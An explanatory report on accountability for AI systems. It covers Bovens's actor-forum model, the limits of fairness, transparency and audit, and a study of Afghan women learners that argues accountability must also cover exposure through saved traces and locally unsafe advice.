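# Situated accountability for AI systems: exposure, context-specific harm and the limits of fairness, transparency and audit

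## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, judge the conduct and impose consequences. Scholars of public administration developed the idea for ministers, civil servants and government agencies. Researchers and regulators now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the conduct is building, buying or running a computer system that makes or influences decisions about people. In situated accountability, what the actor must account for depends on the conditions in which people use the system, and not only on general criteria such as equal error rates. Its proponents want the organisations in charge to answer also for exposure, meaning the ways a system makes a person visible, traceable or open to harm by others around them.

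Suppose a city buys software from a company to detect welfare fraud. The software gives one claimant, a mother of two, a high risk score because a government register still lists a former partner at her address. An official suspends her payments, and she falls behind on rent before anyone corrects the register. The company is the developer because it built the system, and the city is the deployer because it uses it. Either may be the actor, the party that owes an explanation. The mother can complain to an ombudsman or go to court. Each of these is a forum, a person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The account is what the actor tells the forum about the score and the suspension, including its reasons. The actor faces consequences if the forum can order back payment or stop the city from using the software. Welfare is also a high-risk setting in the ordinary sense, because one outdated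 register entry can cause a family to lose its home.

### The relation between actor and forum

Most writers on AI take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether the European Union suffered from accountability deficits, but found the word too vague for that purpose. His narrow definition has seven parts: accountability is (1) a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has (2) an obligation (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, the forum can (5) pose questions and (6) pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

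Each part excludes something that often passes for accountability. A leaflet about the fraud software has no forum, because it is addressed to nobody in particular. A press release that the city writes when and how it likes meets no obligation, although Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Asking claimants' groups for advice before buying the software may be wise, but it is consultation. Accountability comes after the conduct, and advisers cannot pass judgement on what the city later does. The distinction is less clear in practice, because officials who expect hard questions tend to change their plans in advance.

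Giving an account usually involves three stages. If a mother challenges a city's decision to stop her payments, the city first gives the court the score and the register entry behind it. A debate follows, in which a judge may ask why nobody phoned her before stopping the money. The court then decides whether the suspension was lawful.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether accountability requires sanctions. Bovens thinks it requires at least the possibility of them, because an actor that might suffer for a bad answer is doing more than sharing information. His definition nevertheless refers to "consequences" rather than "sanctions", since a forum may also approve or reward, and ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone. The forum can also rely on others to act, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the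 minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all the elements of accountability in clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on their king in 1215. The clause set up a body of twenty-five barons, let any four of them bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and authorized the whole body to enforce the charter by arms. Kun holds that accountability for AI also requires a sanction.

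A public body usually faces several forums at once, so a claim that it is accountable is incomplete unless it says to whom. Bovens lists five types of forum. For the city, they would be the elected council (political accountability), the courts (legal), the audit office or ombudsman (administrative), the professional associations of its staff (professional), and clients, charities and interest groups (social). They want different information and apply different criteria, so the same conduct can satisfy the auditor and fail in court. The social forums are the weakest, and Bovens left open whether they amount to full accountability, because they often have no power to judge or sanction. Yet people harmed by a system usually meet its deployer in these forums, as clients or members of the public. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites Ruth Grant and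 Robert Keohane's example of the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect.

### From officials to algorithms

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) applied Bovens's model of accountability to software. The review selected 93 core articles from 242 published in English between 2008 and 2018, and sorted their arguments by the parts of the model: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the account and its criteria, and the consequences. For software, the review found more than one of each part.

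Wieringa divides the actors who may be held accountable into those who decide on a system and its specifications, those who develop it and those who use it. Each may be an individual, a department or a whole organisation. In the welfare case, someone had to decide how many innocent claimants the software could flag for each fraudster it caught. Specifications often omit that trade-off, so a programmer at the company may have set it without telling the city. The official's role depends on the software's design. The software may recommend a suspension and wait for consent (a human "in the loop"), go ahead unless someone stops it ("on the loop"), or act with no human oversight ("out of the loop"). An official who clicked "approve" therefore has a different account to give from one who never saw the file.

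Wieringa also divides the account by time, into what an actor should explain before anyone writes code (ex ante), during design and testing (in medias res) and after release (ex post). The early questions cover who is building the system and who will use it, what it should do, why anyone needs it, where and when it will run, and whom it will affect. The location matters most when an outside company builds the system, because that company must respect the norms of a place it may not know. Timing matters because software can keep applying one reading of a law for as long as it runs. Wieringa proposes a modular account, in which each forum receives the parts it needs, and warns against giving a forum too much information as well as too little.

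Wieringa is less hopeful about consequences. She contrasts vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, with horizontal accountability, where the obligation is only moral. Corporate self-regulation is mostly horizontal, so public outrage is about the only pressure the forum can apply. Ombudsmen and auditors fall in between, with little or no formal power of their own. Many authors in the review call for new oversight bodies, but few describe how one would work.

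### Responsibility, liability, answerability

Everyday English lets "accountable", "responsible", "liable" and "answerable" stand in for one another. In the welfare case they come apart.

Responsibility ties a person to a task or an outcome. It can concern a future duty, such as the official's duty to check the register, or a past act, such as causing the loss. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of accountability across several disciplines, repeats an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick. Two strangers meet on a bus because a third passenger did not take the seat between them, and they later marry. That passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever ask for an account of it. Conversely, the head of the benefits office may never have heard of the mother and still have to answer for what a subordinate or a program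 did to her. Lechterman explains that philosophers disagree about this second case, because some treat accountability as a part of moral responsibility and so hold that nobody can be accountable without first being responsible. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi argue in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that the difference lies in outside scrutiny. People can examine their own consciences, but they are accountable only if they answer to someone else.

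Liability comes from legal rules that attach a penalty or a payment to an outcome. Under strict liability, a party must pay even if it did nothing morally wrong. Payment can also be made without any account of what happened. The city, for example, could settle out of court, compensate the mother and never explain how the score came about. There may also be no payment, since software vendors often disclaim liability for their products, as *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) notes.

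Answerability is the duty to answer a forum's questions. Novelli and colleagues treat it as the core of accountability, on three conditions: both sides recognise the forum's authority, the forum can interrogate the actor, and the arrangement limits the actor's power. Cranefield and Oren cite Jonathan Fox's distinction between soft accountability, the capacity to demand answers, and hard accountability, which adds the capacity to sanction or compensate. Accountability as defined in this report requires more than answers.

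### A virtue and a mechanism

Much of the talk about "accountable AI" treats accountability as a virtue, which Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes from accountability as a mechanism. As a virtue, accountability is a quality of the actor, close to a sense of responsibility, and an official or a firm shows it by behaving openly and fairly. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement between two parties in which a forum can call the actor to account afterwards, whatever the actor's disposition.

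Accountability is easy to invoke as a virtue. Dubnick counted between 50 and 70 bills with "accountability" in the title in each two-year term of the US Congress from 2001 to 2006, and most of them barely used the word again. The virtue is also hard to define, because standards of good conduct differ between roles and change over time. Bovens considers accountability useful both as a virtue and as a mechanism, and asks only that scholars study the two separately.

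The difference between accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism matters in practice for AI. Suppose the company behind the fraud software publishes ethical principles, employs a conscientious team and welcomes criticism. It has much of the virtue, but the mother whose payments stopped may still find that no body has the power to make the company answer her. An unwilling company that faces a court with full powers is more accountable in the mechanism sense. This report uses "accountability" to mean the mechanism.

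### What fairness, transparency and auditability supply

Three tools dominate practical work on responsible AI, and each serves one part of the relation.

A fairness test measures whether a system's errors or outcomes differ between groups. Testers of the fraud software might compare how often it wrongly flags single mothers and everyone else. The result gives the forum a standard to judge by, provided that someone has decided how large a gap is too large. There are other standards. In Kroll's example of a credit score, a critic may ask whether it rates risk equally well across demographic groups, whether the lender could defend it in litigation, or whether the resulting distribution of risk is morally right. These standards involve two questions that engineers and lawyers easily confuse: whether a system follows the rules laid down for it, and whether those rules are right. A fairness test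 can answer the first question when the rule concerns groups.

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, its use or its decisions, and it supports the informing stage of accountability. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite for accountability but not enough for it, because information can be disclosed without any particular forum scrutinising it. Wieringa adds that published code shows how a system works, but not why the city using it judged it good enough or wanted it in the first place.

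Auditability means keeping enough evidence, and giving enough access, for someone to check a system against stated criteria. It lets the forum test what the actor says. *Accountability Capture* (2025) treats any record-keeping as potential support for accountability, so long as the records help someone give an account to a forum. Kroll argues that such evidence matters most where nobody could write the correct rule in advance, so a reviewer has to judge afterwards which behaviour was acceptable.

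Suppose the city's software errs equally often for every group, its documentation is on the city's website, and its logs are complete. The mother has still lost her payments, and none of this obliges anyone to hear her, rule on her case or pay her back. Someone has to apply the standard, someone with the right to ask questions has to read the documents, and an auditor has to open the logs, which can otherwise sit on a server for years. An audit office with legal powers is a forum, but those powers come from a statute, however good the logs are.

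Auditing has the same gap. Kun compares the accountability process with seven stages of an AI audit that Ojewale and colleagues drew from interviews and a review of 435 audit tools. The stages that gather information correspond to the forum's request and the actor's reply. The first stage, which looks for possible harms, corresponds only loosely to the step at which someone hands a task to the AI. No stage is explicitly for debate between auditor and actor. Instead of a sanction, there is "audit advocacy", in which auditors inform an audience in the hope of change. The resulting publicity can hurt a company but has no binding force.

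### What is settled and what is not

The relational definition of accountability now largely prevails. *LAAF* (2026), a systematic review of 122 studies on applications of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), found it dominant among the studies that define accountability. Cranefield and Oren report a "minimal consensus" across disciplines that accountability means answering to those with a legitimate claim, holds between parties, is retrospective, and concerns behaviour.

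Researchers agree on the words used to define accountability, but they have studied some parts of the relation less than others. Across the 122 studies it reviewed, *LAAF* found that disclosure and human oversight received substantive treatment most often, and enforcement and redress least often. None of the eight public test sets it catalogued measures how well enforcement works. It rated only 28 of the studies as high in quality, and much of the rest was conceptual or simulated, so the literature is a better guide to what researchers propose than to what works. *LAAF* also warns that documentation, the cheapest mechanism, is "the easiest to mistake for accountability".

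The political scientist Lindberg complained that the terms "actor" and "forum" give old ideas new names and blur the line between accountability and other limits on power, and counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature. The complaint has some force as intellectual history, but these plainer terms have an advantage for AI. The older model starts from a principal who delegates power to an agent, and the mother in the welfare case delegated no power to anyone.

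A newer dispute is whether the AI system itself can be the actor. According to Lechterman, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that a program cannot be responsible for wrongdoing but can be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Cranefield and Oren want software agents that can give accounts to one another and demand them. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues instead that a system with no consciousness and no concept of punishment cannot take in a sanction, which leaves the process incomplete. *Follow the Norm* (2026) warns that users who see a machine as human-like start to treat it as the accountable party. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) makes a more practical demand for a verifiable link from each action to the software agent and from the agent to the person or organisation behind it, since even perfect surveillance of an anonymous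 agent does not identify a defendant. The sceptics' case is stronger where someone needs redress, because deleting the fraud software might protect the next claimant, but only the city or the company can repay the current claimant's rent. The rest of this report therefore treats the actor as a person or an organisation, though finding the right one among many contributors can be difficult.

The definition also leaves open what the account has to cover. Lechterman argues that accountability involves checking conduct against standards people have already settled, and cannot determine what those standards should be. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats "for what?" as a part of the accountability relation that must be specified in each setting, and includes harms that the law does not yet recognise. In the welfare case, the obvious answer is the wrong score. But if the city's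 investigators also questioned the neighbours, a full and truthful account of the score could leave out what those neighbours, and perhaps the former partner, learned about the mother.

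## Why say that accountability must also cover exposure?

In the welfare case, the mother is exposed when investigators ask her neighbours who sleeps at her flat. The neighbours learn that the city suspects her of fraud, and she has to go on living among them. Equal error rates, public documentation and complete logs would not change that. Behmanush, Weber and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Designing Safe and Accountable GenAI as a Learning Companion* that where studying is itself dangerous, accountability must address exposure as well as fairness, transparency and auditability. Their evidence comes from women in Afghanistan, where the Taliban closed secondary schools and universities to women after taking power in 2021. Some of these women now teach themselves online with generative AI, software that writes text or code on request.

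### The design sessions

The researchers recruited through Code to Inspire, a coding school for girls in Afghanistan, and asked respondents to refer others. Their February 2025 survey drew 143 responses, and 140 of the respondents, all women aged 18 to 34, consented to take part. Of these women, 56% used generative AI every day and another 33% used it several times a week. The researchers then chose 20 at random from those who attended an introductory session.

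The 20 women took part in participatory design, in which a product's intended users help decide what it should be. They met on Zoom in five groups of four in May and June 2025, for about three hours each time, with two facilitators. Before one woman could attend, the researchers had to go through a male gatekeeper at the consent stage.

In each session, the women first discussed what they had last asked a generative AI tool, what such tools offered them, what went wrong and what they would want instead. They turned this discussion into their own scenarios, then judged four storyboards that the researchers had drawn in advance against them. In one storyboard, Nazanin, a self-taught programmer with poor internet access, finds a tutor on WhatsApp that gives her step-by-step hints. Facilitators noted which elements the women would keep, drop or change. Where a storyboard involved other learners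 or a platform, the women did not want to register under their own identity, and they wanted the exchange to stay inconspicuous on a shared device. The sessions produced 12 scenarios, 12 storyboards by participants and about eight hours of audio.

One researcher then drafted a list of codes (labels for recurring topics), and the team revised it. Requests for quick deletion, use without registration and access without a real name began as separate codes and ended up in one group on privacy, security and anonymity. Two people applied the final list independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). The two coders achieved 72% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which researchers conventionally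 call "substantial". Kappa measures whether two readers find the same topics in the same transcripts, not whether the women judged their danger correctly or whether other women would describe it in the same way.

### What the women described

The participants wanted these tools. Having lost classmates and teachers, they described generative AI as a peer "sitting beside" them, a patient mentor, and someone to rehearse with before talking to clients on freelance sites such as Upwork. They would have given up a good deal by following advice to simply stop using it.

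They also described the risks of using it. Some relied on shared devices, and some could face serious trouble if even a relative found out what they were studying. They spoke of being monitored by their households and possibly by the authorities. One participant said that "even asking for information from this tool might cause problems". Another said that for girls the smallest lapse in privacy could lead to many difficulties.

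Other dangers came from the advice itself. The tools recommended working in an internet café or studying in a public place that men also use. One suggested building a dating app as a programming project, which could cause family conflict here, though it would be an ordinary exercise in many countries. Participants also complained about poor fit more than danger, such as code that needed a powerful computer, career advice meant for richer countries, and complete answers that left them with an "illusion of learning".

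From these accounts, Behmanush and colleagues conclude that accountability must address what remains on the device, what others can infer from use, and whether a plausible suggestion becomes unsafe in local conditions. They name two kinds of harm. A trace harm comes from what use leaves behind, such as a saved history or a registration record. A boundary harm comes from a reasonable-looking suggestion that breaks a social or legal limit the person lives under. If a brother finds an old chat about the programming language Python and takes the phone away, the learner suffers a trace harm. If she follows the advice about the internet café and someone punishes her for going out, she suffers a boundary harm. The dating app suggestion could cause both, because it crosses a limit and the chat containing it stays on the phone. The system may have made no mistake in the ordinary sense, since the Python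 advice can be correct and the café can have the best connection in town.

### What the evidence can support

The women talked about privacy, personal security and restrictions, while "exposure", "trace harm" and "boundary harm" are the researchers' terms. The coding produced six themes, including "safety, privacy, and trace control", but accountability does not appear in any of them. The claim about accountability is therefore an interpretation of the women's worries and needs its own defence.

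Twenty people from one country cannot show how common these dangers are. Fourteen of the 20 had a background in computer science, and recruitment ran largely through a coding school. Women whose families watch them most closely were probably the least able to spend three hours on a video call, so the sample may understate the danger. However, nearly nine in ten survey respondents used generative AI at least several times a week, and the survey cannot show whether most of them can manage the risk or simply have no better way to study.

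The women's statements mostly concern risks that they foresaw or were already working around. No woman in the published quotations traces an injury to a particular saved chat. The researchers also had no working system to test, so they can report that participants asked for quick deletion and anonymous use, but not whether either would have made anyone safer. The women also wanted offline access to their chat histories and regular summaries of their progress. These requests are in tension with quick deletion, since a tool can meet them only if it stores some information.

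The paper's statistics measure a rise in the women's hope, which would not show whether developers should answer for exposure even if the rise lasted. On a questionnaire about long-term goals, the average score rose from 31.5 before the sessions to 34.8 afterwards (p = .01). Scores also rose for "agency", the women's belief that they could reach their goals, and for "avenues", the paths they could see towards them. The abstract gives p = .01 for agency and .03 for avenues, but the results table reverses these values. The table must be right, because its t-statistic is larger for avenues (2.9) than for agency (2.2), and with the same participants a larger t gives a smaller p. The study had no control group, so the scores may have risen because the women enjoyed the company or wanted to please the researchers.

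The testimony is the useful evidence for the accountability claim. It is fairly good evidence that the risk of such harm exists, because the women know their own households better than any developer does, but it is weak evidence of how often the harm occurs.

### The argument in steps

Behmanush and colleagues do not set out their reasoning formally. It can be reconstructed as follows.

1. Those who build or run an AI system must account for serious harm that they could foresee and could have made less likely.
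2. In some settings, a system can bring serious harm on its users through what it leaves behind, what it reveals to people around them, or what it advises them to do.
3. Developers and deployers can foresee some of this harm and can make it less likely, for instance by not requiring registration.
4. The harm can occur even if the system works equally well for every group, its documentation is public and its records are complete.
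5. An account that covers only fairness, transparency and auditability can therefore leave out harm for which the actor must answer.

The sessions in Afghanistan support the claim that such settings exist. One hypothetical case is enough to show that a system can be fair, open and well documented and still expose its users. An AI tutor could save every learner's chats, announce this in its published policy and keep complete logs for auditors. It would treat everyone alike, disclose its practices and be easy to audit, but the chats would still be on a shared phone, where other people could read them.

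Foresight is harder to establish. A company that offers one product worldwide may not know that some of its users share a phone with relatives who object to their studying. Once researchers have published this, the company can no longer claim ignorance, but it may still be unable to tell which users are in danger. It can also reply that it is not responsible for the ban on women's schooling or for relatives who search phones. Those who punish the learner bear most of the blame. But *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* counts everyone whose faulty action contributed to a harm as a possible accountable actor, and it includes people at heightened risk in the forum, even if they have not yet been harmed. The company would have to answer for its own choices, such as saving chats by default, and the government for the ban.

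The premise that actors must account for foreseeable and avoidable harm is a moral claim that no design session could establish. Many people would accept it for a manufacturer of ladders or medicines. The dispute is over whether saving a chat history is faulty conduct when most users welcome the feature and are not harmed by it.

Behmanush and colleagues write in their introduction that in such contexts "accountability is fundamentally about exposure". The argument supports only the weaker claim that accountability includes exposure, along with wrong answers, biased answers and anything else a developer may have to answer for.

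### Does anyone hold the narrow view?

Behmanush and colleagues say that accountability is more than fairness, transparency or auditability, and cite four works directly afterwards. None of the four argues that accountability is only those things, though a reader could assume that they do.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* lists privacy violations and manipulation among the harms an actor may have to answer for, and allows for harms that new technologies have yet to produce. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) define accountability as being answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts, a definition broad enough to include exposure. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) come close to arguing that accountability must cover exposure when they warn that standardised measures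 of impact can miss harms that depend on people's circumstances.

*Responsible Adoption of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Dotan, Parker and Radzilowicz, 2024) is a less obvious choice, because it offers no theory of accountability. It reports on a semester of discussion at the University of Pittsburgh, with a committee of 29, focus groups with 19 participants and a survey of 144 people, mostly faculty. It links accountability to transparency by asking people to disclose their use of generative AI and explain it in relevant detail. But it separately asks universities to minimise discrimination, misinformation, physical and mental harm, and damage to reputations, and its participants raised breaches of privacy and confidentiality. To protect the data that people enter into the tools, it advises universities to investigate the vendors' policies, whereas the women in Afghanistan were worried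 about people in the same house.

The four works probably support this argument, since Behmanush and colleagues cite them earlier in their paper for the view that accountability involves more than a model's performance. The narrow view is better understood as a habit than as a theory. A company can compute error rates, publish documentation and keep logs without knowing where its users live or who else handles their phones, so it tends to produce these when asked to be accountable. On this reading, the paper's contribution is modest. Earlier work allowed for harms of this sort, and Behmanush and colleagues add descriptions of two of them and identify relatives as people from whom a user may need protection.

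### Where "situated" comes from

The idea that accountability depends on where people stand predates generative AI and goes back to a debate about objectivity in science. Haraway (1988) argued in *Situated Knowledges* that all seeing happens from somewhere, with particular eyes or instruments. A spy satellite and an insect's compound eye, for example, organise visual information differently. Haraway therefore rejected the belief that science sees the world from no particular place, calling it a "god trick". Haraway also rejected the belief that scientific claims are only moves in a struggle for power, which would leave feminists with no way to say that a bad account of the world is false. Both beliefs were popular at the time. For Haraway, knowledge can still be objective if those who claim it acknowledge where they stand and what they cannot see from there. They then also become answerable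 "for what we learn how to see".

In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production*, Suchman (2000) quoted that phrase and added "for what we learn how to build". Suchman, an anthropologist, had worked for twenty years inside a multinational corporation and described how its engineers lost touch with the people who used their products. In "design from nowhere", anonymous designers deliver solutions to users they know nothing in particular about, because the company wants a product it can ship anywhere. In "detached intimacy", engineers are so absorbed in their own professional world that nobody outside it can seriously challenge them. Under Suchman's alternative, located accountability, designers find out where they stand in the network of people who make, adapt and use a system, and take responsibility for their part in it. Suchman also thought they should stop pretending to control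 the whole network, because they cannot.

The advice about the internet café fits the description of design from nowhere. It assumes the user can leave the house alone, sit among strangers and explain afterwards where she has been. People who can do all of this are unlikely to notice the assumption.

Widder and Nafus later used Suchman's concept in interviews with 27 AI engineers, who build systems largely out of modules that other people have written. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them. "Situated Accountability", a 2021 paper by Anne Henriksen, Simon Enni and Anja Bechmann, examines how Scandinavian AI developers dealt with ethical principles, certification standards and methods for explaining a model's output.

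All of these works emphasize the location of the person who knows or builds, whereas the argument about exposure emphasizes the user's location. Behmanush and colleagues cite none of them, and their use of "situated" can be traced to work by Michael Katell and colleagues on "situated interventions" for algorithmic equity. Still, the older literature offers an explanation that the Afghan study lacks. General criteria can have blind spots even when careful people write them, because those people also see from a particular location. This does not show that exposure is one of those blind spots, or that a developer has a duty to do anything about it. On Haraway's account, the learners' view is partial too. They know what a relative might do on finding a chat, but may know little about what the company stores on its servers.

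### Is exposure only privacy or safety under another name?

A critic can accept everything the women said and still object to the conclusion on the grounds that they asked for privacy, which already has a large literature and a body of law. On this view, calling it "exposure" and making it part of accountability introduces a new term without adding any protection.

The objection is stronger than it may seem, because the best-known philosophical theory of privacy, Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, is itself about context. The theory, set out in a 2004 article and a 2010 book, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. Judging it means asking who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes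 (such as in confidence or in return for payment). For example, a patient's diagnosis flows appropriately from patient to doctor but not from doctor to employer.

In the saved chat, the information is about the learner and consists of her questions about Python. She gave it to a tutor, on terms like those between a student and a teacher. When her brother opens the chat, both the recipient and the terms change. Contextual integrity is therefore enough to identify the wrong without the word "exposure".

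One difficulty with Nissenbaum's theory is that it starts from the norms that people in a setting already follow. Some households may accept that a father or brother can inspect a young woman's phone, and by that norm the flow of information is proper. Nissenbaum gives established norms only a presumption in their favour, so one can criticise them by asking how they affect people's freedom and interests and whether they serve the purposes of the setting. One can therefore use the theory to condemn the inspection, but this means making a moral judgement about the household's rules.

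Boundary harm fits privacy less well. When a tool tells a learner to work in an internet café, the advice is dangerous but discloses no information about her, so the natural name for the problem is safety. Together, privacy and safety cover every example in the Afghan study.

| What happens | Is it a privacy problem? | Is it a safety problem? | What the provider might have to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
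| A relative opens a saved chat on a shared phone | Yes | Yes, if the relative may punish her | Saving chats by default |
| A registration record links a learner to the tool | Yes, if the wrong people obtain it | Yes, if they act on it | Requiring a name or phone number |
| The tool recommends an internet café | No | Yes | Advice that assumes she can move freely |
| The tool suggests a dating app as an exercise | Only when someone else reads it | Yes | Offering the same examples everywhere |

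The critic is right that exposure is not a new kind of wrong, but a harm can concern both privacy and accountability, which the objection wrongly treats as exclusive. Privacy and safety supply standards for judging what an actor did, and accountability is the relation in which the actor has to explain itself under those standards. Fairness is also such a standard. A lender may have to answer to a court for unequal error rates, but this does not make fairness part of the relation between them. Exposure is likewise something an actor may have to account for, so including it adds no eighth part to Bovens's definition of accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, names privacy violations among the things for which an actor may be accountable, so she evidently sees no conflict here either.

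Having a separate word, "exposure", has some practical use. A company's privacy staff may look for leaks to outsiders, and its safety staff for instructions on making weapons. Neither team has to ask what happens when a sister's homework is visible on the family phone. The word draws attention to the people around the user, whichever department handles the problem. But a good list of privacy and safety questions could cover those people just as well.

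### An ever-expanding concept

Political scientists worry instead that accountability loses its meaning if it absorbs everything desirable. Mulgan's *"Accountability": An Ever-Expanding Concept?* starts from a core sense of being called to account for one's actions. Writers had stretched the word beyond that core to cover officials' inner sense of duty, institutions that control officials without calling them to account, ways of making officials responsive to the public, and democratic dialogue between citizens. Bovens (2005) similarly complained that "accountability" had become a synonym for loosely defined goods such as transparency, equity, democracy, efficiency and integrity.

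The objection that exposure is a separate good counts at least as much against the narrow view of accountability as against its critics, because transparency and equity are on Bovens's list. Anyone who excludes exposure on that ground must also stop treating a fairness score or a published policy as accountability in itself.

In the extensions of accountability that Mulgan describes, nobody calls anyone to account. Accountability can cover exposure without losing this element. If a regulator can ask a company why its AI tutor saves chats by default, judge the answer and order a change, the word keeps its core sense and only the topic of the questioning is new.

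The Afghan study, however, often loses the core sense of accountability. Behmanush and colleagues propose five "accountability-focused design directions", and only one of them, on safety-first interaction, is mainly about exposure. The other four are group study spaces for learners at the same level, hints in place of complete answers, lessons of 10 to 15 minutes that fit around housework, and projects and practice suited to remote work. These are sensible ideas for a tutor, but it would be odd to call a developer unaccountable because its tutor lacked interview practice. Even the direction on safety describes software features, such as quick deletion, and identifies no forum that could question the developer about them. In Mulgan's terms this is control, a way of preventing bad outcomes without calling anyone to account. The paper says earlier that learners should have oversight, contestation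 and remedy when harm occurs, but it does not return to these when it discusses exposure.

The relational definition leaves open what an account must cover, so a limit has to come from elsewhere. Lechterman's point that accountability checks conduct against already settled standards suggests one. A forum can judge a company's handling of exposure only if there is a standard to apply, whether from privacy law, product-safety law, a contract or the company's own published commitments. If such a standard exists, exposure already falls within accountability, and leaving it out of the account is an omission. Otherwise, "accountability must cover exposure" is a proposal to create a standard, and its supporters have to argue for it as they would for any other duty. Their best argument is that the provider chose the default settings and can easily change them, while a learner who shares a phone may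 not know that the chats are still there.

This limited version of the claim can be defended against both objections. A provider that can foresee exposure and reduce it should have to explain what it did, even if its system is fair, documented and auditable. But the stronger claim, that reducing exposure amounts to accountability, does not hold. For example, a tutor that asked for no name and deleted every chat might protect a learner from her relatives, but she would still have nobody to complain to if its advice put her in danger.

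## What does a fairness test leave out?

A fairness test starts from past cases in which someone has established the truth. To test the welfare software, a tester would divide claimants into groups, such as men and women, and count four outcomes in each: fraudsters the software flagged, fraudsters it missed, innocent people it flagged and innocent people it cleared. The common error rates are ratios of these counts. The false positive rate, for example, is the share of innocent people whom the software flagged. If this rate is about the same in every group, the software passes a test for equal false positive rates.

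### Equal errors and unequal harm

A fairness test that compares false alarm rates counts the people wrongly flagged but not what happens to them next, which can differ greatly between groups. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 innocent claimants, and the software wrongly flags 5% of each. In one group, most people have savings, and 2% of false flags lead to a serious penalty, such as eviction. In the other, people live from one payment to the next, and 40% of false flags do.

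| | Group with savings | Group without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| People wrongly flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that a false flag leads to a serious penalty | 2% | 40% |
| People seriously harmed | 1 | 20 |

To reduce the 20 serious harms to 1 by changing only the software, the city would have to cut the false alarm rate for the group without savings to 0.25%, and the software would then fail the test for equal false alarms.

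A tester who knew the penalties could include them in the test. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) proposes this for loans, where a wrongful refusal hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, and extends the method to any setting with a good estimate of how much a mistake harms a given person. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that if false alarms are worse for members of one group, it may be right to require stronger evidence before flagging them. A test could therefore measure fairness in the example, but the 2% and the 40% would be difficult to find. A city might learn about evictions from court records, but it would rarely hear that a claimant's family had turned on her, and asking would create another sensitive record.

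Equalising error rates can also cause harm. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers screening for diabetes, where making the best decision for each patient would miss 1.7% of White patients with the disease and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. A clinic could bring both figures to 0.7% by using different risk thresholds for the two groups, but it would then screen some White patients at fairly low risk and turn away some Asian patients at fairly high risk.

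### Five abstraction errors

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace such omissions to abstraction, the computer science practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as courts, and that people who look for it in the software alone fall into five "traps".

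- In the framing trap, they test the model without the people who act on its output. A developer may guarantee that a risk score treats racial groups alike, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others.
- In the portability trap, they move a tool to a place with different norms. Even two courts in the same country may have different concerns about fairness.
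- In the formalism trap, they take a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and a formula that looks only at outcomes cannot distinguish the two.
- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how the tool changes the people around it. Judges who see a score for dangerousness at every sentencing may come to care less about rehabilitation.
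- In the solutionism trap, they never ask whether anyone should build the tool at all.

The evictions in the invented example fall outside the frame, and advising Afghan learners to work in an internet café is a failure of portability. Selbst and colleagues show that a guarantee about a model does not automatically hold for the process around it. Their argument rests on examples and earlier studies of technology, so it cannot show how often the traps occur or how much damage they do. They do not reject mathematical definitions of fairness, and they call most of the individual work in the field excellent on its own terms.

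They propose including at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, when testing for fairness, but concede that nobody can include everything. The tester therefore has to choose, and a welfare department is more likely to think of its own caseworkers than of a claimant's neighbours. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) later drew attention to the political conditions that shape such choices.

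### A Mulching Proposal

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) take the solutionism trap to its extreme in their satire *A Mulching Proposal*. They pretend to advise a company that finds elderly people with few social ties, sends drones to collect them and turns them into food. In a mock audit, they judge the company's algorithm unfair because it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 33.3% of white cisgender women and 1.1% of white non-binary people. After the engineers gather more data, every group's rate lies between 41.2% and 56.9%. The rate for white cisgender men stays the same, so the company reaches near-parity by killing far more people in the other groups.

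The company also adds accountability and transparency measures. The drone lists the variables behind its decision and gives its target ten seconds to object. Relatives have 30 days to appeal, and if the company made a mistake, it offers them another elderly person at a discount.

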